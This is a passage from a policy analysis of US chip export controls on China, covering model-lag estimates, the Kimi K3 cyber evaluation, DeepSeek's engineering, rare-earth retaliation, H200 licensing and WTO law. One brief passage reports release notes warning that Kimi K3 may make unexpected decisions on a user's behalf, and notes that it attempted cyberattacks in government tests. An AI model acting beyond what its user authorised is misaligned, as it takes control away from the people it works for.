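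A small gap in scores can correspond to a lag of many months. If the leading model answers 90 percent of a test's questions correctly and a model released eight months earlier answers 87.6 percent, the older model's score is only 2.7 percent lower. Scores bunch together as models approach the maximum on a test. Developers also choose which results to publish, and may tune their models to well-known tests.

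The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 used harder tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski give the details. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, asks a model to develop attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of the previous best open-weight model's 24 percent. But it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5.

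The American models ran without some of their safeguards, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on that one 41-task benchmark. If each task were a simple pass or fail, a score of 32 percent would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The 24 percent scored by its open-weight predecessor would fall within that margin, so the improvement might be due to chance. The gap to the leaders is too large for chance to explain.

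A lag measured between public releases also leaves out models that developers withhold from the public, such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the true lag is longer than seven or eight months. Distillation also complicates the comparison, because a Chinese model that learned from an American model's answers is weaker evidence of what its developer could have done alone.

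Even a perfectly measured lag would not show how much of it the controls caused. If both sides' computing power doubles each year, the earlier delay formula gives the same seven-month lag for a sixfold gap in computing power with tenfold yearly efficiency gains as for a threefold gap with threefold gains. If the controls doubled the gap from threefold to sixfold, they would have added about three months to the lag with tenfold yearly efficiency gains, or nearly five months with threefold gains. Both additions are smaller than the range of lags Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

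### What Chinese developers say and do

Chinese developers have complained about access to chips for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was the company's problem. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computation to train it. The next month, Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

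All of them had reasons to say this. A shortage imposed by a foreign government is a convenient explanation for a late or mediocre model, and it supports requests for subsidies. But Chinese companies also have reasons to hide a shortage from investors, as Zhipu may have done when it said its blacklisting would have no substantial effect. The companies' actions are better evidence than either kind of statement.

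The most telling case is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The obstacle was largely software. Leading developers have used Nvidia's programming tools for many years, exposing faults that Nvidia then fixes, while Huawei's tools are far less mature. Zhipu's image model, which the company said it trained entirely on Huawei chips, shows that such training is possible for at least some models. Huawei's software would improve if more companies trained models on its chips.

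Some of DeepSeek's engineering was a direct response to the controls. The H800 exchanged data with other chips less than half as fast as the H100. To compensate, DeepSeek trained V3 with 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip set aside to manage communication, and arranged the work so that chips calculated while data was in transit. It would have had much less reason to do this with H100s.

Other efficiency measures in DeepSeek's V3 model are weaker evidence of the controls' effect. The model activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and does much of its training arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Both save computation, but American developers with plenty of chips use similar methods because they also want to save money. A shortage of chips may have led Chinese companies to adopt these methods sooner or more thoroughly. Because DeepSeek published its methods, its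 American competitors could use them too, on far more chips.

### Studies of blacklisted companies

Statisticians usually handle a missing counterfactual by finding a comparison group. For the Entity List, they can compare listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones before and after the listing. The estimated effect is

(change in listed companies) − (change in unlisted companies).

The results are mixed. The World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that US restrictions reduced the number and quality of Chinese companies' patents, mainly because the companies worked less with inventors in the United States. But Junhan Wang and colleagues found that listed companies published more scientific papers and made more use of science in their patents. Both findings can be true, since a company that loses its American partners may turn to published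 research.

*Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) compared fields of technology instead of listed companies. Chinese companies produced more patents but had lower productivity and market value in fields where Chinese and American patents drew less on each other. Patent counts are therefore a doubtful measure of success, particularly in China, where local governments have long subsidized patents. A company that patents a replacement for something it used to buy has also made progress, but it may be worse off than when it could buy the original.

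A more basic problem with the comparison groups is that the controls may have hurt the unlisted companies too. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) finds that American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls became more likely to drop Chinese customers in general, including ones that the controls did not target.

Suppose that listed companies go from 100 patents a year to 130 and unlisted ones from 100 to 140. The estimated effect of listing is −10, but the true effect depends on how listing affected the unlisted companies, which these data don't show. If suppliers' caution reduced the unlisted companies' total by 10 patents, they would otherwise have reached 150, and the true effect is −20. If the unlisted companies instead gained 15 patents by taking over their listed rivals' customers, they would otherwise have reached 125, and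 the true effect is +5.

The government also tends to list the most advanced companies and those with military ties, which might have grown faster than their rivals even without the controls and can expect more help from Beijing. Researchers can check whether listed and unlisted companies followed similar trends before the listing, but not whether Beijing treated them alike afterwards.

None of these designs works well for the chip controls of October 2022, which cover every company in China and so leave no unaffected Chinese companies for comparison. Researchers can compare companies that relied heavily on Nvidia with those that did not, but the heavy users are mostly AI developers, whose business also changed greatly when ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after the rule. Studies of the Entity List are therefore a poor guide to the effect of the chip controls, and statistical studies have so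 far revealed little about that effect beyond what counts of chips and models show.

### Russia, a target without a chip industry

Russia faced stricter controls and had far less capacity to make its own chips. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restricted sales of advanced technology, and Nvidia stopped selling there. Russia's leading chip factory, Mikron, uses a process of about 90 nanometres, which leading foundries introduced around 2004. Russian companies had designed more modern processors but relied on TSMC to make them.

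Before the invasion, Russia was a modest competitor. In November 2021 the search company Yandex had the 19th most powerful computer on the worldwide Top500 list, with 1,592 A100s, or about 500 H100-equivalents. In June 2022 Yandex released YaLM 100B, then one of the largest open-weight language models, trained on 800 A100s in 65 days.

Russian developers have since fallen well behind the frontier. Herman Gref, head of the state-controlled bank Sber, said in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest hardware to replace. By 2025 Yandex was building its YandexGPT 5 Pro on the published parameters of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which saved it much of the cost of training from scratch. Sber continued to train its own large models.

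The chip controls are only one possible reason that Russia has no frontier AI developer. Sanctions also cut the country off from Western finance, and the Russian government estimated that about 100,000 IT workers left in 2022. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024. Most countries with economies of Russia's size have no frontier developer either, and nobody has restricted their chips. Russia might well have fallen behind anyway as the cost of training a leading model rose into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

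Leaks also matter more where the legal supply is small. If the 8,000 chips that reportedly reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company were H100s, they had about sixteen times the computing power of Yandex's 2021 machine. That many chips would barely change China's total, but they could equip a serious developer in Russia if one developer got them all.

Russia's experience suggests that a target without a chip industry can adapt by smuggling some hardware and using models that another country publishes. Chip controls did not stop Yandex from downloading Qwen. As long as Chinese companies keep releasing strong models, a state like Russia can use AI that is within about a year of the frontier, regardless of how its own AI development fares.

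### Time bought, self-sufficiency hastened, or no way to tell

People who accept most of these figures still disagree about what they show. Each of their readings makes predictions that better data could test.

| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The controls bought time | Chinese developers stay short of chips, and their lag grows as the gap in computing power widens | The lag shrinks while the gap in computing power grows |
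| The controls hastened self-sufficiency | China's output of chips and memory rises faster than it would have, and approaches foreign performance | Output stays at a few percent of Nvidia's once foreign stockpiles run out |
| Leaks hide the effect | Rented and smuggled chips make up for most of what the controls withhold | Closing the leaks changes little about what Chinese developers release |

The case that the controls slowed China is strong for hardware but weaker for models. China has a small share of the world's AI computing power, its chips are weak, and its factories lack the equipment and memory that the controls restrict. But its models have lagged by well under a year despite its large disadvantage in chips. Those who think the controls worked reply that the lag would otherwise have been even shorter. They also point out that computing power determines how many customers a developer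 can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run, as well as affecting when it releases a model.

Those who think the controls backfired point to a shift in Chinese demand toward domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Nvidia legally delivered about a million processors to China in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip. By June 2026, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026), Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect domestic chips to take nearly all of that market. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said the controls forced the company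 to build its own supply chain or risk obsolescence.

Chinese suppliers' large share of their home market is weak evidence that they are making more chips. If the United States bars Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, their share rises even if their output doesn't. Total output is a better measure, and it is rising slowly. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT had assigned capacity for 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI uses a forecast of 100,000 for 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory in 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 percent as much computing power that year as Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

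It is unclear how much of this growth the controls caused. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its plan for self-reliance in manufacturing in 2015, long before the chip controls. But Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips while they could get Nvidia's, and their orders now fund Huawei's improvements. The controls probably sped up the growth of Chinese chipmaking and also limited how far it can get this decade. A government that needs a lead only until 2030 may accept that tradeoff, but one that wants to deny China advanced AI for much longer should worry about it.

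The sceptical reading rests on the table of China's supply. Smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total, and they are its two least certain parts. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling alone accounts for roughly a third of China's computing power. If half of the supply came through channels that the controls missed or permitted, the history since 2022 shows the effect of leaky controls but is weak evidence of what tighter ones would do.

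The controls have very likely reduced China's supply of chips, though leaks make the size of the effect uncertain. Even at the top of ChinaTalk's range, China would have less than a quarter of the computing power that the leading designers have produced. Buyers of smuggled chips also pay a markup and get no service from Nvidia, and companies that rent abroad can lose access when the rules change, as they did in November 2026.

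Measuring the gap in computing power alone won't show whether the controls slowed China's AI developers. Rhodium Group projects the ratio of America's installed computing power to everything available to Chinese firms. If Washington strictly enforces its controls on rentals and smuggling and stops licensing H200s, the ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it rises to 17 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, but falls to 5 if it grows quickly. Under a looser policy, the 2030 ratio is 5 with slow growth in Chinese chipmaking and 3 with fast growth. A fivefold gap in 2030 could therefore result from strict controls and a strong Chinese chip industry, or from loose controls and a weak one.

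The analyst would also need to know where the chips came from. Production and yield figures from SMIC and CXMT would show whether China was really self-sufficient in chips, and cloud companies' customer records would show how much computing power Chinese companies rented. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would answer.

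The November 2026 rule on rented computing power may provide a better test than anything so far. Some Chinese developers rented heavily abroad and others relied on chips at home, so researchers can compare the two groups before and after the licensing deadline of 17 February 2027. If rentals mattered, the first group should release models later or raise prices. The comparison will be imperfect because both groups may compete for the same chips inside China, which would hurt the second group too. But unlike a comparison that starts in October 2022, it will not coincide with the arrival of ChatGPT.

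### Whether trade pressure has made any developer safer

Slowing a developer is different from making it more careful. No Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have adopted a test for dangerous abilities, or a limit on releasing its models, in order to escape a chip control or a blacklisting.

Chinese companies have made safety commitments for reasons other than trade pressure. Zhipu signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when it faced no US blacklisting. The United States added it to the Entity List eight months later over alleged military ties unrelated to those commitments. In December 2024, Chinese developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry association. The companies may have wanted to reassure foreign customers and governments, but nothing in the public record links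 either set of commitments to a trade measure.

What AI developers do is harder to judge than what they promise. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests, although its developer, Moonshot, is under the same controls as other Chinese companies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot's release notes warn that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf and advise customers to set explicit limits. This advice is useful, but Moonshot could have given it without trade sanctions.

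Companies have changed their conduct under pressure when a government asked for something specific and they wanted to stay in business there. DeepSeek added a warning about false information in Italy and revised its privacy policy in South Korea. Both changes were easy to make, and neither concerned dangerous abilities. After the order of June 2026, Anthropic agreed to give US agencies its models to test before release. That is much closer to a safety practice, but Anthropic is an American company and the order cut off its own sales.

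The United States has not seriously tried to use chip controls to produce this effect, so the lack of evidence does not show that they could never do so. The H200 licences would have been a natural place to start, but none of their conditions requires a Chinese developer to test its models for dangerous abilities.

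## Meeting retaliation and deciding when to ease

A country under export controls can retaliate by withholding goods it supplies. China's strongest counterpart to American chips is rare earths, 17 metals used mainly in powerful magnets for motors, missiles and data-centre equipment. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that in 2024 China mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 percent, and made 94 percent of the most common type of high-performance magnet.

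China first retaliated by restricting materials with relatively small markets. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, and the next day China banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use.

### The rare-earth controls of 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the rule also covered their alloys and compounds, and magnets containing them. By May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier.

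Carmakers suffered first. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week, according to Tech Brew (2025), and its chief executive, Jim Farley, called the company's supply "hand-to-mouth". The IEA reports that manufacturers in Europe and elsewhere also cut production.

Washington responded with export controls. In late May it stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction in early July after Beijing agreed to speed up magnet licences. China's magnet exports recovered, but magnets made elsewhere still sold at a premium.

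On 9 October, nine days after BIS published its rule on affiliates of listed companies, China went much further. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (MOFCOM, 2025) applied Chinese export law to goods made abroad. The law firm Jones Day (2025) notes that China had never done this for rare earths before, and that the new measures resembled American rules.

| Feature | US export controls | China's October 2025 rules |
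|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with domestic content | Usually covered above 25 percent of the value | Listed items covered from 0.1 percent |
| Foreign goods made with domestic technology | Foreign direct product rule | Covered if made with certain rare-earth technologies |
| Companies owned by listed ones | Covered from 50 percent, under the affiliates rule | Covered from 50 percent |

The Chinese rule would have required a foreign company to get Beijing's permission to export a $10,000 magnet assembly if it contained $10 worth of the listed Chinese rare earths. China planned to refuse permission for most military uses. It would decide case by case on items for AI research with potential military uses and on items for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, which would have included supplies for the factories that make Nvidia's chips.

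The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the rare-earth controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion in the United States. The actual loss would depend on how many licences China refused and for how long.

### What the two sides exchanged

Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, then reached a deal with President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) sets out the terms. China would suspend its October controls, issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, end its investigations of American chip companies, and buy soybeans. In return, the United States would suspend the affiliates rule, an export control, for a year, lower its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points, and suspend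 measures against Chinese shipping.

China suspended the October measures in early November, before the parts covering foreign-made goods took effect. A year later, the two sides had not reached a permanent settlement.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Chinese controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
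| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| US affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China extended its suspension of the October rare earth controls until January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) covers the other two minerals measures from 2024. China also extended its pause on restrictions against 16 American organisations and on measures against 11 companies on its "unreliable entity list", according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026).

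The White House was too optimistic in describing the general licences as the "de facto removal" of the mineral controls China had imposed since 2023. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven elements China restricted in April 2025. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China exported more magnets than ever in the first half of 2026 but held back supplies to the United States. Aerospace companies were still short of yttrium that summer, although *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* (Smith, 2026) reports some relief in July.

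The truce has survived new American controls so far. The rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. China can still respond in January by letting its suspension lapse.

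A government planning a chip control can reduce its exposure to retaliation before announcing the control. The IEA estimates that running a stockpile equal to a year of exposed rare-earth imports for all countries outside China would have a net cost of about $200 million. New supply costs far more, around $60 billion over a decade, and takes longer. Even with planned expansions, existing magnet factories outside China would meet less than a fifth of demand outside China in 2035. Manufacturers can also use less rare-earth material. After China restricted rare earths in 2010, Japan worked with its industry and cut demand by 30 percent.

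### Pressure on companies

China can also retaliate against American companies that operate in the Chinese market. In December 2024 its competition regulator began investigating whether Nvidia had broken the conditions attached to its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. In September 2025, during trade talks between American and Chinese officials in Madrid, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. The timing suggests the case was also a bargaining tool, and that November the White House listed ending it among China's promises.

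Another set of Chinese laws puts pressure on companies that obey foreign sanctions. Rules from January 2021 let the commerce ministry forbid compliance with particular foreign measures. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 bars organisations and individuals from carrying out, or helping to carry out, discriminatory foreign restrictions on Chinese citizens or companies, and it lets Chinese victims sue for damages. A foreign chipmaker with a factory in China may therefore be sued in a Chinese court if it cancels an order because of US law.

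Chinese officials have used these powers selectively, probably because they want foreign suppliers to stay. In February 2025 they put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, on the unreliable entity list after accusing it of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang. US law presumes that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour and bans their import, so PVH faced pressure from both governments. In October 2025 China listed TechInsights, the Canadian research company that had found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's AI processor, and barred Chinese organisations from giving it information, which made evidence of export violations harder to collect.

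### What controls cost the state that imposes them

Nvidia earned $17.1 billion from China, including Hong Kong, in the financial year that ended in January 2025, about 13 percent of its revenue. Critics of controls argue that losing such sales leaves less money for research and so weakens the lead the United States wants to protect. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column by a former Republican congressman, opposes chip controls in the annual defence bill, arguing that they would harm the American industry.

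Nvidia's accounts give this argument little support. Its revenue more than doubled that year and its research spending rose by about half, to $12.9 billion, because demand elsewhere was strong. Toolmakers are more vulnerable. Applied Materials got 37 percent of its 2024 revenue from China, about $10 billion, and spent roughly 12 percent of revenue on research. If it lost all its Chinese sales and kept the same ratio, its research budget would fall by about $1.2 billion a year.

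The New York Fed study that found American suppliers dropping Chinese customers also estimated the suppliers' losses. When the government put a Chinese customer under export controls, the supplier's shares fell about 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict. Suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value, and $130 billion in total. They also received less bank lending, earned lower profits and employed fewer people, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced their Chinese partners with American or allied ones.

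The $130 billion fall in share value reflects investors' lower expectations of all future profits, so it is not a yearly cost. Most of the cases concern Entity List additions, not the broad chip rules. But the study shows that suppliers can lose much more than the sales a control directly forbids.

To weigh such costs against security, let *C* be the yearly cost of a control, *L* the damage from an event it might prevent, and *Δp* the reduction in the yearly chance of that event. The control is worth having if

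*Δp* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a control costs $10 billion a year in lost profits, and the danger is a conflict that would cost $2 trillion. The control pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the conflict by more than half a percentage point, but nobody can measure a change in that chance so precisely. Someone who expects AI to decide the next war will find the price low, while someone who thinks the control would only make China get the same models a few months later will not.

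Retaliation can easily be the largest part of *C*. If a rare-earth cutoff stopped a tenth of the exposed American production for one month, it would cost about $12.5 billion, more than the year's lost profits in this example.

### Selling the H20 and H200 again

The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then decided in July to allow them again. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of the deal over magnets. Supporters also argued that Chinese developers who kept using Nvidia's chips and software would stay dependent on them, and that every sale took money from Huawei. Twenty former officials and other experts replied in a letter that the H20 was very good at running advanced models and that its sale would help China's armed forces.

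The requirement to pay 15 percent of revenue for the licences raised another objection, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee to process a licence application. Accepting money to release an item also makes it harder for officials to maintain that security required them to withhold it. The government made very little from the arrangement. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and the government's share of that would have been $7.5 million.

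Trump then offered the much stronger H200 in return for a 25 percent share, under conditions BIS published in January 2026. Beijing again held back purchases.

| 2026 | What happened to the H200 |
|---|---|
| January | BIS moves applications to case-by-case review |
| July | More Chinese buyers have US licences, but deliveries are negligible |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent have received about 10,000 chips each |
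| Early November | About 600,000 chips are waiting in Hong Kong |
| 17 November | Nvidia announces that it has stopped shipping |

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) covers the position in July, and *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026) covers the first large deliveries. Washington had approved ten companies, each of which could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, for a total of up to a million. However, James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

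Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of its total revenue. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, did not explain why shipments had stopped or say whether the halt was permanent. If the 25 percent duty applied to the whole $2.4 billion, the US government collected about $600 million.

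The stock in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with those sales. At about $27,000 a chip, a price reported early in 2026, 600,000 H200s would cost $16 billion. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales in other quarters, or the count may be too high.

If the count of 600,000 H200s is right, Beijing can increase China's computing power by about a fifth by approving the imports. This is based on ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and an H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. Hong Kong counts as part of China under US export law, but it has its own customs border. Washington has already allowed the chips' export, and Beijing now decides when Chinese companies receive them.

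Neither side of the American debate accurately predicted this. The Chinese government limited the sales to protect domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, so the sales did not make China visibly more dependent on Nvidia. They also did not immediately give Chinese developers the million chips that critics feared. Easing the controls earned some revenue, but there is little sign that it changed China's conduct.

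### Whether to make a control negotiable

Washington cannot offer to lift a permanent ban in exchange for concessions, but if officials readily trade a control away, the target may concede nothing and wait for them to lift it.

Suppose access to a chip for one year is worth $10 billion to China. If Beijing expects the ban to last, it should be willing to pay anything below that to have it lifted. If it sees a 40 percent chance that Washington will lift the ban anyway, it should pay no more than $6 billion. Each unexplained reversal raises Beijing's estimate of that chance and lowers the price Washington can get.

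Easing controls in exchange for concessions also rewards retaliation. After China restricted rare earths, it regained access to chip-design software and then to Nvidia's H20 chip, and later secured a pause in the affiliates rule. Other causes contributed, including Nvidia's lobbying, but Beijing had good reason to conclude that its mineral controls worked. These deals also affect allies. A Dutch minister will find it harder to stop ASML from selling machines to China if Washington is allowing chip sales there.

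Trading chips for minerals is risky for Washington because a delivered chip can work for years, while China can end its suspension of rare-earth controls whenever it likes. China's latest extension of that suspension lasts only two months. If Washington makes this trade, it should release the chips in small batches as the minerals arrive. It would be safer to trade the suspension of a rule, as the November 2025 deal did with the affiliates rule, because either side can reverse it.

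Members of Congress want to take the strongest chips out of these negotiations. In August 2025, Trump said he might let China buy a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent. When Xi visited in September 2026, Senate Democrats publicly pressed Trump over export controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). The main bill is the AI Overwatch Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks got into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

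The act would bar exports of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, so the president could no longer offer them to Xi in return for magnets or soybeans, and American negotiators could credibly say so. McGuire supports the act because it would prevent "future backsliding". But the president would need Congress's help to offer those chips in exchange for ending a severe rare-earth cutoff.

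The proposed Blackwell ban would leave the president a good deal of discretion. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that the US government still reviews H200 sales to China case by case. If the ban began in January 2027 and ran for the minimum period, it would expire in mid-2028, more than four years after Nvidia announced Blackwell. By comparison, Trump agreed to allow H200 sales only about two years after Nvidia announced that chip.

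On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass it within days, but it was not yet law as of 9 December.

### Trade law and the security exception

On paper, world trade rules restrict export controls. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), generally forbids export bans and restrictive export licences and requires members to treat one another equally. A chip export control that singles out China conflicts with both duties unless an exception applies.

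The United States relies on Article XXI, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and other supplies for armed forces, or be taken during war or another "emergency in international relations". Washington holds that each state alone decides whether the exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel rejected that reading in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It ruled that panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to it, though it found in Russia's favour.

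China filed a WTO complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle national security questions, and the case appears to have stopped at the consultation stage. Even a Chinese victory might change little, because a losing state can leave the ruling unresolved by appealing it. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments.

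This weakness now protects China too. In 2014 the United States, the European Union and Japan won a WTO case against Chinese limits on rare-earth exports, and China removed its quotas, which it had defended mainly as a conservation measure. Its October 2025 notice cites national security instead, which would let China rely on the same exception as the United States.

Trager and colleagues propose barring imports from countries without certified AI rules, which raises a different legal problem that they discuss in an appendix. A general import ban is hard to justify as an emergency response. Article XX of the GATT may provide a better justification, because it allows measures necessary to protect human life or health if they don't discriminate arbitrarily.

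The closest precedent is a US ban on shrimp from countries that Washington had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body ruled against the way Washington applied the ban, partly because Washington had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. In 2001 the appeals body accepted a revised version that certified any programme comparable in effectiveness to the American one. An AI import ban would have a better chance of surviving a WTO challenge if its members negotiated with outsiders first and certified laws that differed from their own but achieved the same safety.

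### American pressure on European digital rules

The United States has also used trade threats to defend its technology companies against foreign regulation. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August he threatened to raise tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory, and to limit their purchases of American chips.

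The European Union has been less willing to give in to US pressure. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and the social network X €120 million in December, both under laws other than the AI Act. The US trade representative's office then named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in retaliation, including Mistral AI, France's best-known developer of language models. A threat to cut off Mistral's access to customers or chips could therefore punish an AI developer for a regulator's decision about a social network.

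The EU has kept its digital laws, but it has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. American pressure may have contributed, though many European companies also wanted the delay, and the Commission denied giving in to Washington.

Such threats weaken a market ban before a regulator imposes it. A developer has less reason to comply if it thinks its own government will get the ban lifted. In the earlier example of a market worth €200 million a year, a 30 percent chance of a lasting ban justified spending up to €54 million a year on compliance. If American pressure reduces the chance to 10 percent, that limit falls to €18 million.

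An EU law in force since December 2023 lets the bloc respond to economic coercion by restricting a foreign state's access to public contracts, services and investment. Using it against American cloud or AI companies would hurt the many European businesses that rely on them. A qualified majority of member governments must first agree that coercion has occurred, so Washington can try to dissuade them one at a time.
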